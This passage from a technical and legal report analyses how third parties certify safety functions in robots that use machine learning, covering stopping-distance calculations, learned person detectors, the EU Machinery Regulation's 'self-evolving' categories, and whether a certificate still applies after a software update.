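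2. Trace the wiring and the software to confirm that the safety controller can stop the motors whatever the network commands. The network must not be able to change the distances, switch the function off or disturb the controller through a shared processor or power supply.
3. Rate the scanner, controller and power switches together on the PL or SIL scale.
4. Measure how long the arm takes to stop at top speed, at full stretch and with its heaviest load, and calculate the separation distance from the result.
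5. Replace the network with a program that sends the worst commands, move a test object into the field and time the stop.

The assessor can then support a statement of this form:

> for every command u and every distance d: speed(u, d) ≤ v_max(d)

The statement covers every command the network could send, however likely. It does not require anyone to define the right answer for every camera image, as a proof about the network itself would. The scanner, controller and brakes must work for the statement to hold, and the PL indicates how dependable they are.

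Step 2 probably warrants the most scrutiny, because a maintenance menu or a shared cable can connect parts that the design drawings show as separate. The learned component still affects how often the safety function has to act, as with the delivery robot's path planner.

Assessors certify such functions individually. In 2023, TÜV Rheinland certified 13 safety functions on two MiR mobile robots, including the emergency stop, overspeed and personnel detection (The Robot Report, *MiR AMRs receive 13 safety certifications from TÜV Rheinland*, 2023). A function also protects people only when it is switched on. SGS certified Fairino's arms on the condition that they operate inside safety fences whenever their collaborative functions are not engaged.

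### A separation distance with numbers

The required distance has to allow for everything that happens between a person's approach and the arm's standstill:

> S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

v_h is the person's speed, v_r the arm's speed, T_r the reaction time and T_s the stopping time. B is the distance the arm covers while braking, C allows for how far a hand can intrude before the sensor registers it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a small UR5 arm. The braking distance below assumes that the arm decelerates at a constant rate.

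| What uses up the distance | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The person keeps approaching until the arm stands still | 0.8 m/s × (0.08 s + 0.15 s) | 18.4 cm |
| The arm keeps moving until the brakes act | 0.3 m/s × 0.08 s | 2.4 cm |
| The arm moves while braking | 0.3 m/s × 0.15 s ÷ 2 | 2.3 cm |
| A hand intrudes before the sensor registers it | fixed allowance | 8 cm |
| The measured positions of person and arm are slightly wrong | 2 cm + 2 cm | 4 cm |
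| Total | | about 35 cm |

More than half of the total distance comes from the person's movement. The paper uses a speed of 0.8 metres per second for the person because the workspace was small. The machinery standard ISO 13855, which Ding and colleagues used to place their light curtain, sets 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. At those speeds, the distance grows to about 53 and 63 centimetres respectively, with the same robot. If worn brakes doubled the stopping time, the original 35 centimetres would become 49.

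The controller can also use the formula in reverse to find the highest safe speed at the current distance. The arm in the example slows by 2 metres per second every second when braking. If a person one metre away approaches at 0.8 metres per second, the arm could move at up to about 1.1 metres per second. If the person might approach at 1.6, the limit falls to about 0.7.

The 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 moved the distance formula into a normative annex, which is binding on anyone who claims conformity. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the new edition also ties distance monitoring to functional safety more explicitly than the earlier specification did. Running the correct formula on an unreliable controller would therefore not be enough.

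Limits of this kind add some production time. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot with a spherical stop zone around each link. The zones grew as the robot sped up, and production took 11% longer than it would have without any safety stops. The system recalculated the zones every 0.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 16 centimetres in that time, so an assessor would have to include the delay in the reaction time.

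### The Mantis MR-1 and Agility's Digit

Mantis Robotics sells the MR-1, an industrial arm designed to work at high speed without fences. According to Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot* (2026), SGS Fimko, the Finnish subsidiary of SGS, certified the arm under ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. Mantis says the arm has 47 safety functions, all certified to PL d, and that the most common robots have 17. The number alone means little, because one maker may count a speed limit on six joints as one function and another as six.

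The MR-1 carries 5 kilograms, reaches 90 centimetres and moves at up to 10 metres per second. At that speed, it would travel 80 centimetres during the worked example's 0.08-second reaction time, before the brakes acted. It therefore has to detect people and slow down well before they are within reach. The space the arm needs in a particular factory also depends on the gripper, the load and where people walk, so the PL d rating does not determine it.

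Mantis advertises its MR-1 arm as "physical AI", so it matters what the safety functions rely on. *Fenceless MR-1 Robot Sets New Benchmark for Human-Robot Safety* says that AI gives the arm its three-dimensional awareness of its surroundings and that a system called SafetyCore runs the range-based object detection. If SafetyCore stops the arm using measured distances alone, that stop is a good example of a safety function that does not depend on the learned component. But the published accounts do not make clear whether SafetyCore contains anything learned. A buyer should ask Mantis for the list of certified functions and the sensors each one uses.

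Current versions of Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot from Agility Robotics, have an onboard safety controller that can step in when the main control system makes a bad decision. They still work behind physical barriers, as Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains. The next model, Digit 5, is designed to work near people without barriers. It uses AI algorithms and new sensors to detect people, and stops or sits down if necessary, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Digit 5 will ship in 2027 and that a pendant from FORT Robotics will let a supervisor stop it by hand.

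Agility is building the detection system on NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer. The companies announced this in June 2026 and said that NVIDIA's inspection lab would help check Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity "before final third-party certification" (GamesBeat, *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety*). Certification had therefore not yet happened, and neither Claims Journal nor Koetsier reported a certificate in the autumn.

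In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive had already said "we have solved it" about working safely near people. She may be right about the engineering, but a buyer in December 2026 has only the company's claim to rely on.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting power to an industrial arm locks its brakes and holds it in place, but cutting power to a two-legged robot makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. After Agility Robotics connected its humanoid robot Digit to an external safety controller, Digit would fall if communication between the two failed. The company later added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a controlled halt without falling (heise online, *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*).

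A controlled halt is better than a fall, but it weakens the argument for certification. The robot stays upright during the stop only if its balance controller works, and that controller may be learned. If it is, the assessor can no longer conclude that the stop is safe regardless of what the learned component does, because in the worst case the robot falls.

Ding and colleagues faced this difficulty when calculating the distance for their humanoid's light curtain. The stopping time depended on the balance controller and on where the robot was in its stride, so they could only use the longest time they had measured. They described the resulting distance as a bounded value and did not claim that it was certified. An assessor who measures 59 independent stops can be 95% confident that no more than one stop in twenty takes longer than the slowest one measured, which is far too weak a result to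 demonstrate the failure rates in PL d.

The humanoid can also walk towards the person, so their speeds add. If it needs one second to stop and keeps walking at 1 metre per second throughout, while the person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the gap closes by 2.6 metres, compared with 35 centimetres in total for the small arm. The safety zone must also include the area where the robot might fall.

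Fraunhofer IPA measured how hard a humanoid robot hits if it does not stop in time. A 35-kilogram Unitree G1 walking forwards at about 1 metre per second struck with a force of roughly 530 newtons at its belly and 510 at its chest, more than twice the pain threshold for the human abdomen. According to the guide, larger and heavier humanoids could cause irreversible injuries.

Sitting down, as Digit 5 can do, is promising because a seated robot should stay put without power. But sitting down takes time, and the balance controller has to work until the robot is down. A maker could certify the safety function more easily if the robot moved only where it could fall without reaching anyone, though this would again require much of the space that fences take up.

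No international standard for such machines is finished. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In mid-2026, ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed it as a committee draft under consultation. National standards bodies still have to vote on a later draft, and Fraunhofer IPA expected publication in 2028. A project to adopt the standard in Europe began in March 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

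The draft covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a hospital corridor. A separate second part will cover integrating these robots into particular applications. China's industry ministry has proposed, in a draft guideline, at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028 (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

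Fraunhofer IPA advises makers to borrow from existing standards until the ISO standard is ready, and to explain which requirements they have adopted. A certificate issued before then should also list those requirements, because two assessors could reasonably borrow different ones.

### Detectors of people that are themselves learned

A laser scanner stops a robot whether the obstacle is a person, a pillar or a cardboard box. The scanner is easy to assess because it does not distinguish between them, but for the same reason the robot stops constantly in a crowded warehouse. Agility's chief executive wants the company's Digit robot to recognise that someone in the aisle is a human and "not a stone pillar", which requires a more sophisticated detector, usually a learned one.

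If a safety function relies on a learned detector, the assessor has to evaluate that detector too, using the kinds of evidence described in earlier sections, which have the same gaps here. The controller and brakes may still qualify for PL d, but their failure rate does not include the people the detector misses. Suppose people approach a robot 20 times an hour and the detector misses one approach in 10,000. The stop then fails about once every 500 hours, which is 2,000 times the maximum rate for PL d.

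Agility acknowledges the problem and wants developers to measure the performance of safety-related AI and detect its failures. It also wants makers to keep monitoring performance after deployment. Both would help, but monitoring after deployment reveals some failures only when someone is already close enough to the robot to be hurt.

The risk depends heavily on whether the learned detector can cancel a conventional scanner's stops or only add its own. If it can only add stops, the scanner's protection remains in place when the detector misses a person. If it can cancel them, one mistake may remove that protection.

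NVIDIA has published a design of the second kind for autonomous forklifts that load trailers. Inside a trailer, a forklift's own sensors tend to mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. The design therefore uses cameras in the building and a learned system to track people in the loading area. While the forklift is inside the trailer and no one is in the area, the system mutes the forklift's onboard safety functions. It turns them back on when a worker enters the area.

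The design has sensible safeguards. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, dimmed lights and other unfamiliar conditions, and reactivates the onboard functions if it finds any. The final decision logic runs on a processor isolated from the main AI computer. This protects it from crashes and software faults on that computer, but not from a wrong report that the area is empty. TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept, but a buyer would still need evidence of how often the system misses workers in the actual building.

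Better conventional sensors may reduce the need for such arrangements. In June 2026, the Norwegian company Sonair announced certification to SIL 2 and PL d for a three-dimensional ultrasonic sensor, according to New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*. It can detect an arm or a tray that sticks out above the flat plane that an ordinary laser scanner covers. But a robot that has to treat people differently from pillars will still need a way to tell them apart.

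### Harm within every speed and force limit

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident asks a humanoid, "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." The robot could turn the tap slowly, keep its distance and touch nobody, and still fill the bath with water hot enough to scald. A distance monitor would not intervene. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* gives a similar example, in which pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The arm may make the same movement in both cases.

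One view is that conventional limits are still sufficient if engineers choose enough of them. A mixing valve that never lets out water above 44 °C makes the bath safe whatever the learned component outputs, and an assessor can test the valve in minutes. The maker can also exclude hot drinks from the robot's intended use. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, who heads the humanoid maker, distinguishes machines that are clever on average from machines that are safe in the worst case. His company's robot combines AI with independent safety-critical control, and the independent control makes a worst-case guarantee possible.

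The GRASP researchers argue that robots also need the judgement to recognise when something in the room makes a reasonable request dangerous. They propose explicit rules for the AI, safety checks at several stages and training data that includes safety information. On this view, an assessor also has to examine the learned component to find out whether its judgement is sound.

A mixing valve can protect residents from scalding baths because someone anticipated the hazard and because temperature is easy to measure. A general-purpose robot in a care home might also give the right pills to the wrong resident, serve nuts to someone with an allergy or lock a confused patient out on a balcony. Speed, force and temperature sensors cannot detect that the pills are going to the wrong resident. Engineers could add a barcode check for the pills, but each further hazard would need its own device, and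 they cannot build one for a hazard they have overlooked.

Those who favour conventional limits can reply that an assessment of a robot's judgement would offer more assurance than its evidence could support. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Showing that it makes a dangerous misjudgement on at most one request in 100,000 would take about 300,000 representative requests with no such misjudgement. On this argument, a maker should restrict the robot to tasks whose hazards engineers can control, and accept that it will be less useful.

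That reply is convincing for a robot that carries linen or packs trays. It is much weaker for a humanoid whose selling point is doing whatever residents ask, because restricting it would make it a different product. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* treats semantic, physical and operational safety as separate layers, none of which is perfect alone. This seems right for general-purpose robots, as long as nobody uses good test results on judgement to justify loosening the physical limits.

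The assessor of a care-home humanoid could certify the stopping function to performance level d (PL d), and report separately how many ambiguous requests the robot was given in testing and how often it chose a dangerous action. If nobody tested the robot's judgement, the certificate should name the tasks it excludes, such as running baths, so that the care home knows to keep a member of staff present for them.

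## "Self-evolving behaviour" and when European law requires a third party

Makers of most machines sold in Europe don't have to hire an outside assessor. They can examine the product themselves, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, which indicates that the product meets EU requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires an outside assessor for some machines with learned software from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the text as first printed). According to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, makers must follow the older Machinery Directive through 19 January and the new law from the next day, with no period when they can choose between them.

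The Machinery Regulation covers delivery robots, industrial arms and humanoids. It does not cover cars, which have their own EU approval law, or machines designed for the military, the police or temporary research in laboratories.

### The two categories for learned software

Part A of the Regulation's Annex I lists six categories of product for which the maker always needs a notified body. Two concern software with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One covers safety components, which companies sell separately, such as a camera unit that robot makers buy to detect people. These components can also be software alone. The other covers machines with an embedded system of this kind that has not been sold separately, such as a hospital robot whose maker trained its own detector.

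For an embedded system, the compulsory assessment covers only that system. If the delivery robot's detector kept learning and triggered the brakes, a notified body would have to assess the detector and its role in stopping the robot. The maker could still declare for itself that the battery, edges and cargo flaps met the law. The notified body's identification number would appear next to the robot's CE mark, so a hospital could easily conclude that the notified body had examined the whole machine.

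A maker can also buy a detector that has already passed a third-party assessment. The robot then does not need its own third-party assessment merely because it contains the detector, but the maker still has to assess how the detector works with the rest of the robot.

### What the notified body examines

The maker chooses the notified body and one of three procedures.

| Procedure | What the notified body examines | What the maker does alone |
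|---|---|---|
| Type examination (module B), followed by module C | the technical file and at least one sample machine | ensures that every later machine matches the approved type |
| Full quality assurance (module H) | the quality system for design, production and testing, plus the technical file for one model in each category | ensures that each model and each machine meets the law |
| Unit verification (module G) | one individual machine | builds and documents the machine, and declares that it meets the law |

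Type examination suits a robot built in series. The notified body reads the technical file, checks that the sample matches it, and runs or commissions tests. If the maker has not followed a harmonised standard, the notified body checks whether the maker's own solution meets the Regulation's essential health and safety requirements.

When sensor data control safety-related operations, the technical file has to describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the maker developed, tested and validated it. The Regulation's list of documents does not mention the training images or network weights themselves, so an assessor who wants to relabel 500 images or run a formal verifier has to ask for them.

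A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years and must identify the product by type number. As with the Fairino arms, a type number may not be enough to identify a learned component, but the Regulation also requires the machine to show which safety-relevant software it is running. A hospital could therefore read the version from the robot, but it would need to know which version was approved. The notified body can name that version in the conditions of the certificate.

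After type examination, no third party has to check that the robots leaving the factory match the sample. The notified body can disregard the documents that explain how the maker will keep production consistent. The maker could therefore switch to a cheaper camera network unnoticed.

Under full quality assurance, the notified body returns for periodic audits. The first audit includes a visit to the maker's premises, and at least one auditor must have experience with the technology. The notified body may also visit unannounced and test products, but it does not have to, whereas the rules adopted after the PIP scandal require this of medical device assessors. A hospital should therefore ask whether the notified body has made any unannounced visits.

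Unit verification suits a single installation, such as a robot cell built for one hospital's supply room. If no suitable standard exists, the notified body decides which tests are appropriate.

The Regulation also makes it harder for a maker to shop around for a lenient assessor. In all three procedures, the maker must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body. A notified body that refuses a type-examination certificate must inform the other notified bodies, but it need not inform hospitals, and it can release the contents of its evaluation report only with the maker's agreement.

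### Does a network with fixed weights evolve?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Some systems go on learning after the sale, but most learn during development and then keep the same weights until the maker installs a new version. The phrase could cover only the first kind or both.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, favours the broad reading. It argues that the risks come from the adaptive nature of machine learning, not only from continued learning. A safety component with a fixed, pre-trained network would therefore generally count as self-evolving. Intertek's example is a network that monitors factory equipment for anomalies. Its weights never change, but it can respond to new patterns. The broad reading would bring companies like Intertek more work, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it.

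The example is not very convincing, because a laser scanner also responds correctly to new objects and nobody would call it self-evolving. The broad reading could even cover a simple formula for stopping distance if engineers had used machine learning to fit its two constants to measurements. An outside assessment of such a formula would add little to what ordinary functional safety methods already provide.

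Several passages in the Regulation fit the narrow reading better. The maker's risk assessment has to include hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life. Another passage restricts changes to settings during the machine's "learning phase", including changes the machine makes itself. Recital 12, part of the introduction explaining the legislators' aims, describes machines that can learn new actions and become more autonomous. These passages are hard to apply to a network that stopped learning before it left the factory. The wording of the category also favours the narrow reading, because "self-evolving behaviour" would add nothing to "machine learning" if all machine learning were self-evolving.

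The best support for the broad reading is in recital 54, where the legislators explain that these systems need a third party because four characteristics can increase the risk: data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A fixed detector depends on its training data and is as opaque as one that keeps learning. If it misses patients lying on the floor because its training data included none, freezing its weights makes that error permanent. The narrow reading would exclude most of the networks now in use, although they have at least two of the four characteristics.

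Recital 55 does not settle the matter for fixed networks. It excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A fixed network fits the first description once it is on sale, but it fits the second poorly, because nobody programmed the rule by which it recognises a person. The legislators seem to have had in mind conventional programs and machines that keep learning, and a fixed network is neither.

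On balance, the narrow reading has a modest advantage because it fits the wording of the Regulation better. The broad reading fits the reasons for the Regulation better, but the recitals that state those reasons can only help a court interpret the wording, not replace it. Relying on the narrow reading to launch a product would still be risky, because a national authority could take the broad view, find that the maker had wrongly assessed its own product, and demand corrections. If the maker did not make them, the authority could order a withdrawal or recall.

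### The Commission's unfinished guide

The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation. According to the minutes of its *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the guide will clarify the law with examples and best practices, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the law. Most manufacturers and notified bodies would probably still follow a clear answer in the guide.

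The subgroup working on AI-powered safety functions had 41 members in November 2025, according to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025). Three drafting teams were due to deliver texts by 12 January 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by a company that sells compliance software, the Commission had published four chapters by 11 November 2026. They cover protection against corruption (meaning tampering with software and data) and control systems; seating and restraints; vibrations; and overhead power lines. At that date, the editorial group had still not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions.

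The Commission planned to publish the complete guide before the end of 2026, but as of early December no published chapter answered the question about fixed networks. A maker planning to sell a robot in late January therefore has to decide without official guidance or ask a notified body that may also be waiting for it.

### Five cases under the two readings

The choice of reading matters more for some systems than for others. The table shows whether a notified body would likely have to be involved, assuming that each detector triggers a protective stop.

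| System | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed person detector, sold separately | yes, unless suitable harmonised standards cover it | yes |
| Fixed person detector, built into the maker's own robot | no | yes, for the detector |
| Built-in detector that the maker retrains each quarter | probably not, if people approve each version | yes, for the detector |
| Built-in detector that adapts its thresholds on site | probably yes, for the detector | yes, for the detector |
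| Learned planner behind a conventional stop | no | no |

A fixed detector sold separately probably needs a notified body even on the narrow reading, because Part B of Annex I lists all protective devices designed to detect people, whether or not they use machine learning. The maker of a Part B product may assess it without a notified body only by following harmonised standards that are specific to the category and cover all the relevant requirements.

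At the meeting in April 2025, an industry representative asked whether makers would be exempt from third-party assessment if those standards were late. The European Commission replied that makers could not legally avoid it. At the same meeting, the representative of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, possibly because few machines used AI for safety. A year later, *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, an account by the construction equipment industry's association CECE, listed AI-based safety as one subject of an analysis of gaps in the standards.

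If the robot's maker builds the same detector into its own product, the narrow reading gives the opposite result, because the detector is no longer a separately sold component and a delivery robot is not on either list. Two identical networks could therefore be treated differently just because a supplier sold one of them separately. This is awkward for the narrow reading, because in recital 54 the legislators wanted a third party to assess self-evolving safety systems whether or not they were sold separately.

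For the detector retrained each quarter, the answer depends on who or what makes the change. If developers collect new images, train a new version, test it and approve its release, the detector is not evolving by itself. The case is much less clear if robots upload images every night, a program retrains the network, and the new version goes out without anyone reviewing it. The maker could then hardly argue that the system was fixed just because its weights stayed the same between updates. Once a notified body has approved a type, it must also approve changes that may affect conformity, so a maker with quarterly updates should agree with it early on how to handle them.

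Suppose a third detector raises its confidence threshold whenever nurses mark a stop as needless. Its weights stay the same, but its behaviour changes with experience after the sale. The word "partially" in the Regulation seems to fit this case well. The maker could object that a written formula, not machine learning, adjusts the threshold. That objection is weak if the formula controls when a learned detector stops the robot.

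Whatever the category, the Regulation forbids changes to settings, including changes the machine makes itself, if they could lead to hazardous situations. The maker would therefore have to set a limit the threshold could never pass. An assessor should test the detector at that limit, because later settings may be less safe than the factory setting.

The planner is the easiest case. If a conventional scanner and safety controller stop the robot whatever the planner commands, the planner does not ensure a safety function and does not require a notified body under either reading. This changes if the maker relies on the planner for protection, for example by shrinking the scanner's stop zone on the grounds that the planner keeps the robot at a distance. A two-legged robot that needs a learned balance controller to stop without falling may also lack a fully conventional stop, so the dispute over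 fixed networks applies there too.

A machine whose planner keeps learning must also meet some requirements that apply whether or not the planner performs a safety function. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer can assess compliance with these requirements itself.

### The AI Act hands machinery back

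The rules for high-risk AI in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, were originally going to apply directly to machinery. These rules cover areas such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The legislators signed the regulation on 8 July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July, three days after publication. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 on 16 June, with 174 abstentions.

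The AI requirements are supposed to return through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them in a delegated act, a detailed law it adopts under powers given by the Parliament and the Council. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical rules for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules start for high-risk AI in the products that remain in Section A.

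For about eighteen months, notified bodies will therefore assess learned safety functions under the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements. One of these is that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. An assessor can use this requirement to object to a detector that misses wheelchair users, but it sets no detailed criteria for the training data. The amendment also appears to have no fallback that would apply the AI Act's requirements directly if the Commission missed its deadline.

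The legislators argued that the two laws might overlap and that machinery needs rules suited to the sector. The potential overlap was a real problem, since the Commission had no definitive answer when Ireland asked at the April 2025 meeting whether a maker would need one notified body for machinery and another for AI. A single set of requirements would make it easier for one assessor to examine the detector, the brakes and the connection between them. The amendment also lets makers use standards written for the AI Act until equivalent ones exist for machinery.

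The legislators cite the lack of standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Industry representatives had also called for a delay to the Machinery Regulation's AI requirements, according to IBF Solutions. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objected in a reply to a joint industry paper on that law, pointing out that notified bodies can be accredited to assess AI machinery without harmonised standards. Accreditation includes checking whether their procedures match the state of the art and their staff are competent, with demonstrations on test models and information from makers of AI machines.

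ETUC is right that an assessment does not have to wait for a standard, since the Regulation sets out what notified bodies should do without one. But two competent bodies may then choose different tests and reach different results on the same detector. ETUC's objection is strongest against postponing third-party assessment altogether. It does not address the concern about overlapping laws, which a well-written delegated act could resolve without weakening the safeguards. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by a French organisation that works on occupational risks, likewise says that the effect of the change depends on what the delegated act contains.

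Two limits are already visible in the amendment. The articles that the delegated act must reflect do not include the AI Act's duties for deployers. A hospital using a cleaning or delivery robot may therefore no longer have a duty under the AI Act to assign competent supervisors or keep the robot's logs for six months. (Some uses of AI remain high-risk for other reasons. A reception robot that recognises visitors' emotions, for example, could still come directly under the AI Act.)

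The other limit comes from the meaning of "self-evolving". The delegated act will cover machinery AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, and one condition for that classification is that the product must undergo third-party assessment. On the narrow reading, a delivery robot with a fixed, built-in detector doesn't have to, so its maker could avoid both the notified body and the new AI requirements. The Commission could reduce this problem by stating in its guide that fixed detectors count as self-evolving, or by using its power to amend Annex I.

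### UL 3300 in the United States

In the United States, by contrast, the workplace safety agency OSHA requires outside approval for many electrical products, whether or not their software learns. OSHA recognises UL 3300, so a laboratory it has approved for that standard can certify a service robot such as Tally for American workplaces. An American hospital that wants a third party to assess a robot's learned person detector should therefore require that assessment in the purchase contract and name the detector.

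## What happens to a certificate when the system changes

Suppose a third party certifies the person detector in a hospital's delivery robot. Over the next five years of use, the robot's tyres wear, the hospital rebuilds a ward, and the maker updates the software. The certificate may still apply after some of these changes but not others.

### Five kinds of change

| Change | Example | What it alters |
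|---|---|---|
| Wear | tyres lose grip, the camera lens gets scratched | this one robot, but not the approved design |
| Changed surroundings | a glossy new floor, nurses in darker uniforms | only the conditions |
| Software update | developers rewrite the path planner | the certified object, on every robot that installs the update |
| Retraining on fleet data | developers train the network further on images from 500 robots | the certified object, on every robot that installs the new weights |
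| Learning on the machine | the robot adjusts its own network after each shift | the certified object, differently on each robot |

Engineers have long experience with wear. If worn tyres lower the friction coefficient from 0.5 to 0.35, the robot needs about 15 centimetres instead of 10 to stop from 1 metre per second. Fitting new tyres restores the approved design. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, in its rules on machines breaking up during operation, requires instructions to state how often to inspect the machine and, where appropriate, when to replace worn parts. A scratched lens is a harder case because it alters every image the network receives. Few makers will know how many scratches their network tolerates, but an assessor could ask them to test it.

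A robot's error rate can rise suddenly when its surroundings change, even if the robot itself does not. The hospital can tell that the glossy floor is outside the certificate's scope if the certificate is limited to matt floors. But if the certificate doesn't mention uniforms, nobody has a reason to suspect that new ones could affect the robot's detector.

Retraining on fleet data produces one new version, which the developers can test before release. But if the robots save images only when they detect a person, the new training set will contain none of the people they missed. If each robot instead learns on its own, a fleet of 500 will have 500 different versions after one night. To support even the claim that a robot misses no more than 1% of people, each version would need 299 test approaches without a miss, or 149,500 a day for the fleet.

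### The version argument

The argument that a certificate lapses with an update has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The certificate concerns one version of the system.
2. An update produces a different version.
3. A small change in a network's weights does not by itself limit how much the network's behaviour changes.
4. Therefore the certificate does not apply to the updated system.

The assessor's evidence comes from one version of the system, although some certificates name only a type number and remain legally valid after an update. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) defines auditing as a check on present or past behaviour, so an audit cannot cover a version that does not exist yet.

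An update matters to a certificate if it can affect the behaviour that the assessor examined. Correcting a spelling mistake on the robot's screen produces a new version, but it gives no reason to repeat the brake tests. In a conventional program with well-separated parts, engineers can often show that a change cannot affect the examined behaviour. In a neural network, however, the same weights contribute to many different answers, so retraining the detector to recognise trolleys may also alter how it recognises people.

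A small change in a network's weights can change what the robot does, because each layer can enlarge a difference from the layer before. If 20 layers each double a difference, a tiny change at the start could be about a million times as large at the end (2²⁰). Real differences usually stay far below that, but the upper limit that can be guaranteed is too loose to be useful. The robot also turns a gradual score into an all-or-nothing decision. If it stops only when its confidence is at least 50%, a drop from 51% to 49% makes it drive on.

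Large changes in the weights can also be harmless. If an engineer swaps two units in a layer along with all their connections, many weights change position but every answer stays the same. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to the difference in behaviour. A verifier can sometimes calculate a useful limit on that difference for a small network, and tests can measure it for a large one.

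Such tests have to compare individual answers. Suppose the old and new networks each find the person in 9,800 of 10,000 test images. The new one may have found 100 people that the old one missed, and missed 100 that the old one found. If the 100 newly missed people are all wheelchair users, the robot has become more dangerous to wheelchair users even though the network's score hasn't changed.

### What carries over to the new version

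A maker can reply that most of the robot is unchanged and that the new version passed the old tests again. This is a good reply about the evidence, because the assessor's findings about the battery, the edges or the brakes still hold if the update cannot affect them. The maker has to show that it cannot, because parts can depend on each other. For example, the scanner's stop zone depends on the robot's top speed.

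Repeated tests are new evidence about the new version, so they carry over only the design of the test. But an assessor can carry over a failure rate by comparing the two versions directly:

> error rate of the new version ≤ error rate of the old version + rate at which the two disagree

This holds because the new version can be wrong only where the old one was also wrong or where the two disagree. Suppose an assessor has shown with 95% confidence that the old detector is wrong on at most 0.1% of corridor images. Both versions then process 3,000 fresh images and agree on every one, so they disagree on at most 0.1% of such images, with the same confidence. The new detector is therefore wrong on at most 0.2% of images, with at least 90% confidence, since each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being false.

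Nobody has to label the images for this comparison, so a maker could use a million of them. Retraining is useful only if the new network sometimes disagrees with its predecessor, and people have to look at the disagreements to see which version was right. The images must also be representative and largely independent of each other.

This method does not work well for a path planner. The planner determines where the robot goes and what its camera records next, so a recording made with the old planner soon stops matching what the camera would record with the new one. Evaluators therefore have to test the new planner while it drives the robot, either in a simulator or in a real corridor.

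A certificate issued for one version of a system does not apply to the next version. Some of the evidence behind it still does, and an assessor can reuse that evidence to issue a new certificate with less work.

### Freezing the system

A maker can avoid the problem by blocking all updates. The certificate then continues to describe the robot, except for changes caused by wear. This suits a robot arm that packs the same trays in a fenced cell for ten years.

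A full freeze suits a hospital corridor less well because it leaves every mistake and security hole in place while the surroundings keep changing. A partial freeze is often more practical. The maker can leave the detector and safety functions unchanged and still repair the radio software, provided that an assessor has confirmed that the radio software cannot alter the rest of the system.

### Reassessment after a substantial modification

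Lawmakers can also allow changes and require a new assessment when a change is large enough. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a change after the machine has gone on sale or into use is a "substantial modification" if it meets all of these conditions:

- The maker did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- Dealing with this requires new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

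The change can be physical or digital. Whoever makes it takes on the manufacturer's legal duties and must assess the machine again, with a notified body if the machine's category requires one. Private users who modify a machine for their own use are exempt. If a hospital's technicians mount a tall rack on the delivery robot and the robot then needs a counterweight to stay upright, the hospital has probably become a manufacturer.

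The definition fits learned components less well. Suppose a contractor retrains the robot's detector on the hospital's own photographs, and it starts to miss more wheelchair users. The maker did not plan this change, and it increases the risk. But reloading the old weights may fix the problem without a new guard, protective device or counterweight. As the definition is worded, this dangerous change might not count as a substantial modification.

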